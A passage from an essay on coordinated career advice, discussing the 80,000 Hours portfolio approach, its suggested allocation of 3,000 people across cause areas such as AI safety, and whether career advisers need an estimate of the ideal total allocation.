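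Henry at first blames the adviser, but then decides that it only told each person what they had most reason to do. Hayward concludes that there are two kinds of moral reason, one for individuals responding to what others will probably do and one for members of a group that could act together. Neither kind always outweighs the other, but they no longer conflict once people can rely on each other to cooperate. Hayward thinks that creating this reliance is the role of social norms and political organisation.

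This is too lenient on the adviser if the aim is to assess real career advice. Unlike Henry, his adviser knows how many people it has spoken to, and it could put them in touch with each other. It could also collect conditional pledges. In the earlier example where other work achieves nothing until 400 people do it, 900 people in AI and 100 elsewhere produce 90 units of good. If 300 of the 900 each promised to move if the other 299 did, the total would rise to about 133, and nobody would risk moving alone.

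Self-fulfilling advice can also build up a field. An adviser who sends hundreds of people into AI safety may make each of them more useful than the adviser would have estimated by considering one person alone.

### The portfolio approach

The portfolio approach that 80,000 Hours recommends has three steps:

1. List the opportunities that are good enough for the community to pursue.
2. Work out the best allocation of the community's people among them.
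3. Choose what would best move the community towards that allocation over the coming years.

In the portfolio approach, a person still decides at the margin in the last step, but only after considering everyone else. If they treated other people's choices as fixed, they would look for the best job left open. With the portfolio approach, they also consider jobs that others would fill, because taking one might free someone who is needed more elsewhere.

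80,000 Hours accepts that the community won't make every useful swap. It describes a range, with groups where nobody responds at one end and groups where everyone will move to any worthwhile job at the other. Real communities lie in between, so it advises people to give more weight to the group's needs where others are more responsive.

It has also published a rough guess at the best allocation, assuming everyone agrees about which problems matter most. The headcounts below show that allocation for a community of 3,000 dedicated people.

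| Type of work | Share | People out of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The most effective area | 40% | 1,200 |
| The next one or two areas | 23% | 690 |
| Research on which problems to prioritise | 12% | 360 |
| Neglected areas that might later rank at the top | 15% | 450 |
| Areas with a high probability of success | 10% | 300 |

Diminishing returns are only one reason for a community to spread its people across problems. People who explore an unfamiliar problem can tell the rest of the community what they find, so exploration is worth more to a group than to one person. 80,000 Hours suggests spending 5% to 30% of the community's resources on exploration, and guesses that the actual figure is lower. Visible successes in improving global health and reducing factory farming also help the movement's reputation.

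A further reason is compromise. Suppose one person values a first project at 10 units and a second at 11, while other members of the group value them at 30 and 10. 80,000 Hours thinks the person should usually choose the first. The others' opinion is evidence that it is better than the person thinks, and giving up a little to help them makes them more willing to help in return. By this reasoning, someone who ranks AI first might still take an excellent opportunity in global health.

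80,000 Hours warns that its percentages could easily change by 10 points or more. The percentages are based on the assumption that each area can absorb a similar number of people. An area where returns diminish faster should get a smaller share of people, and disagreement about priorities should spread people more widely across areas. In a footnote about funding, 80,000 Hours says that returns probably diminish much faster in AI safety than in global health, so the community could end up spending most of its money on global health even if AI safety started out much more effective. It didn't expect this to happen when it wrote the article.

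The shares also depend on what counts as one area. If AI risk is a single area at the top of the list, it gets 40%. But Todd's book ranks loss of control, AI-enabled concentration of power and pandemics almost equally. If loss of control gets the 40% and the other two split the next 23% evenly, work on AI gets about 52%, not counting any AI projects in the remaining categories.

### Whether advisers can ignore the total

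The second step of the portfolio approach is to estimate the best total allocation, and the third is to compare that allocation with the present one. The approach needs an estimate of how many people should work on AI in total, which is what critics ask for, so defenders who accept shares like these can't say, as some do, that career advice has nothing to do with that number.

A defender can still say that the number needn't be exact. If the top area's 40% share could be off by 10 points either way, the ideal number there would be between 900 and 1,500 of the 3,000 people. If only 600 worked there, the next suitable person should join them. If 2,100 did, the next person should probably go elsewhere. But if 1,400 did, the shares wouldn't show which was better, and the choice would depend on the person's abilities and the jobs available.

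When 80,000 Hours wrote the article, it thought the community was probably still short of a balanced allocation, so people would do the most good in the top areas. This argument supports advice to work on AI without specifying the exact share of people each area should have. But it depends on the community's overall allocation, so it can go out of date. Todd's rough estimate of how the movement divided its people was for 2019.

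Defenders can also repeat that outsiders staff most other fields, so the movement can give lopsided advice without leaving those fields short of people. But this argument too depends on a view of the whole field, including whether outsiders will replace the specialists who leave for AI. If they won't, defenders can't also promise that comparative advantage will keep those jobs filled.

A person choosing a job can ask the employer who else would take it and what that person would do otherwise, and then decide without knowing the ideal split of 3,000 people between fields. An adviser writing a career article needs at least a rough idea of that split, because it determines when to stop recommending the same field to readers.
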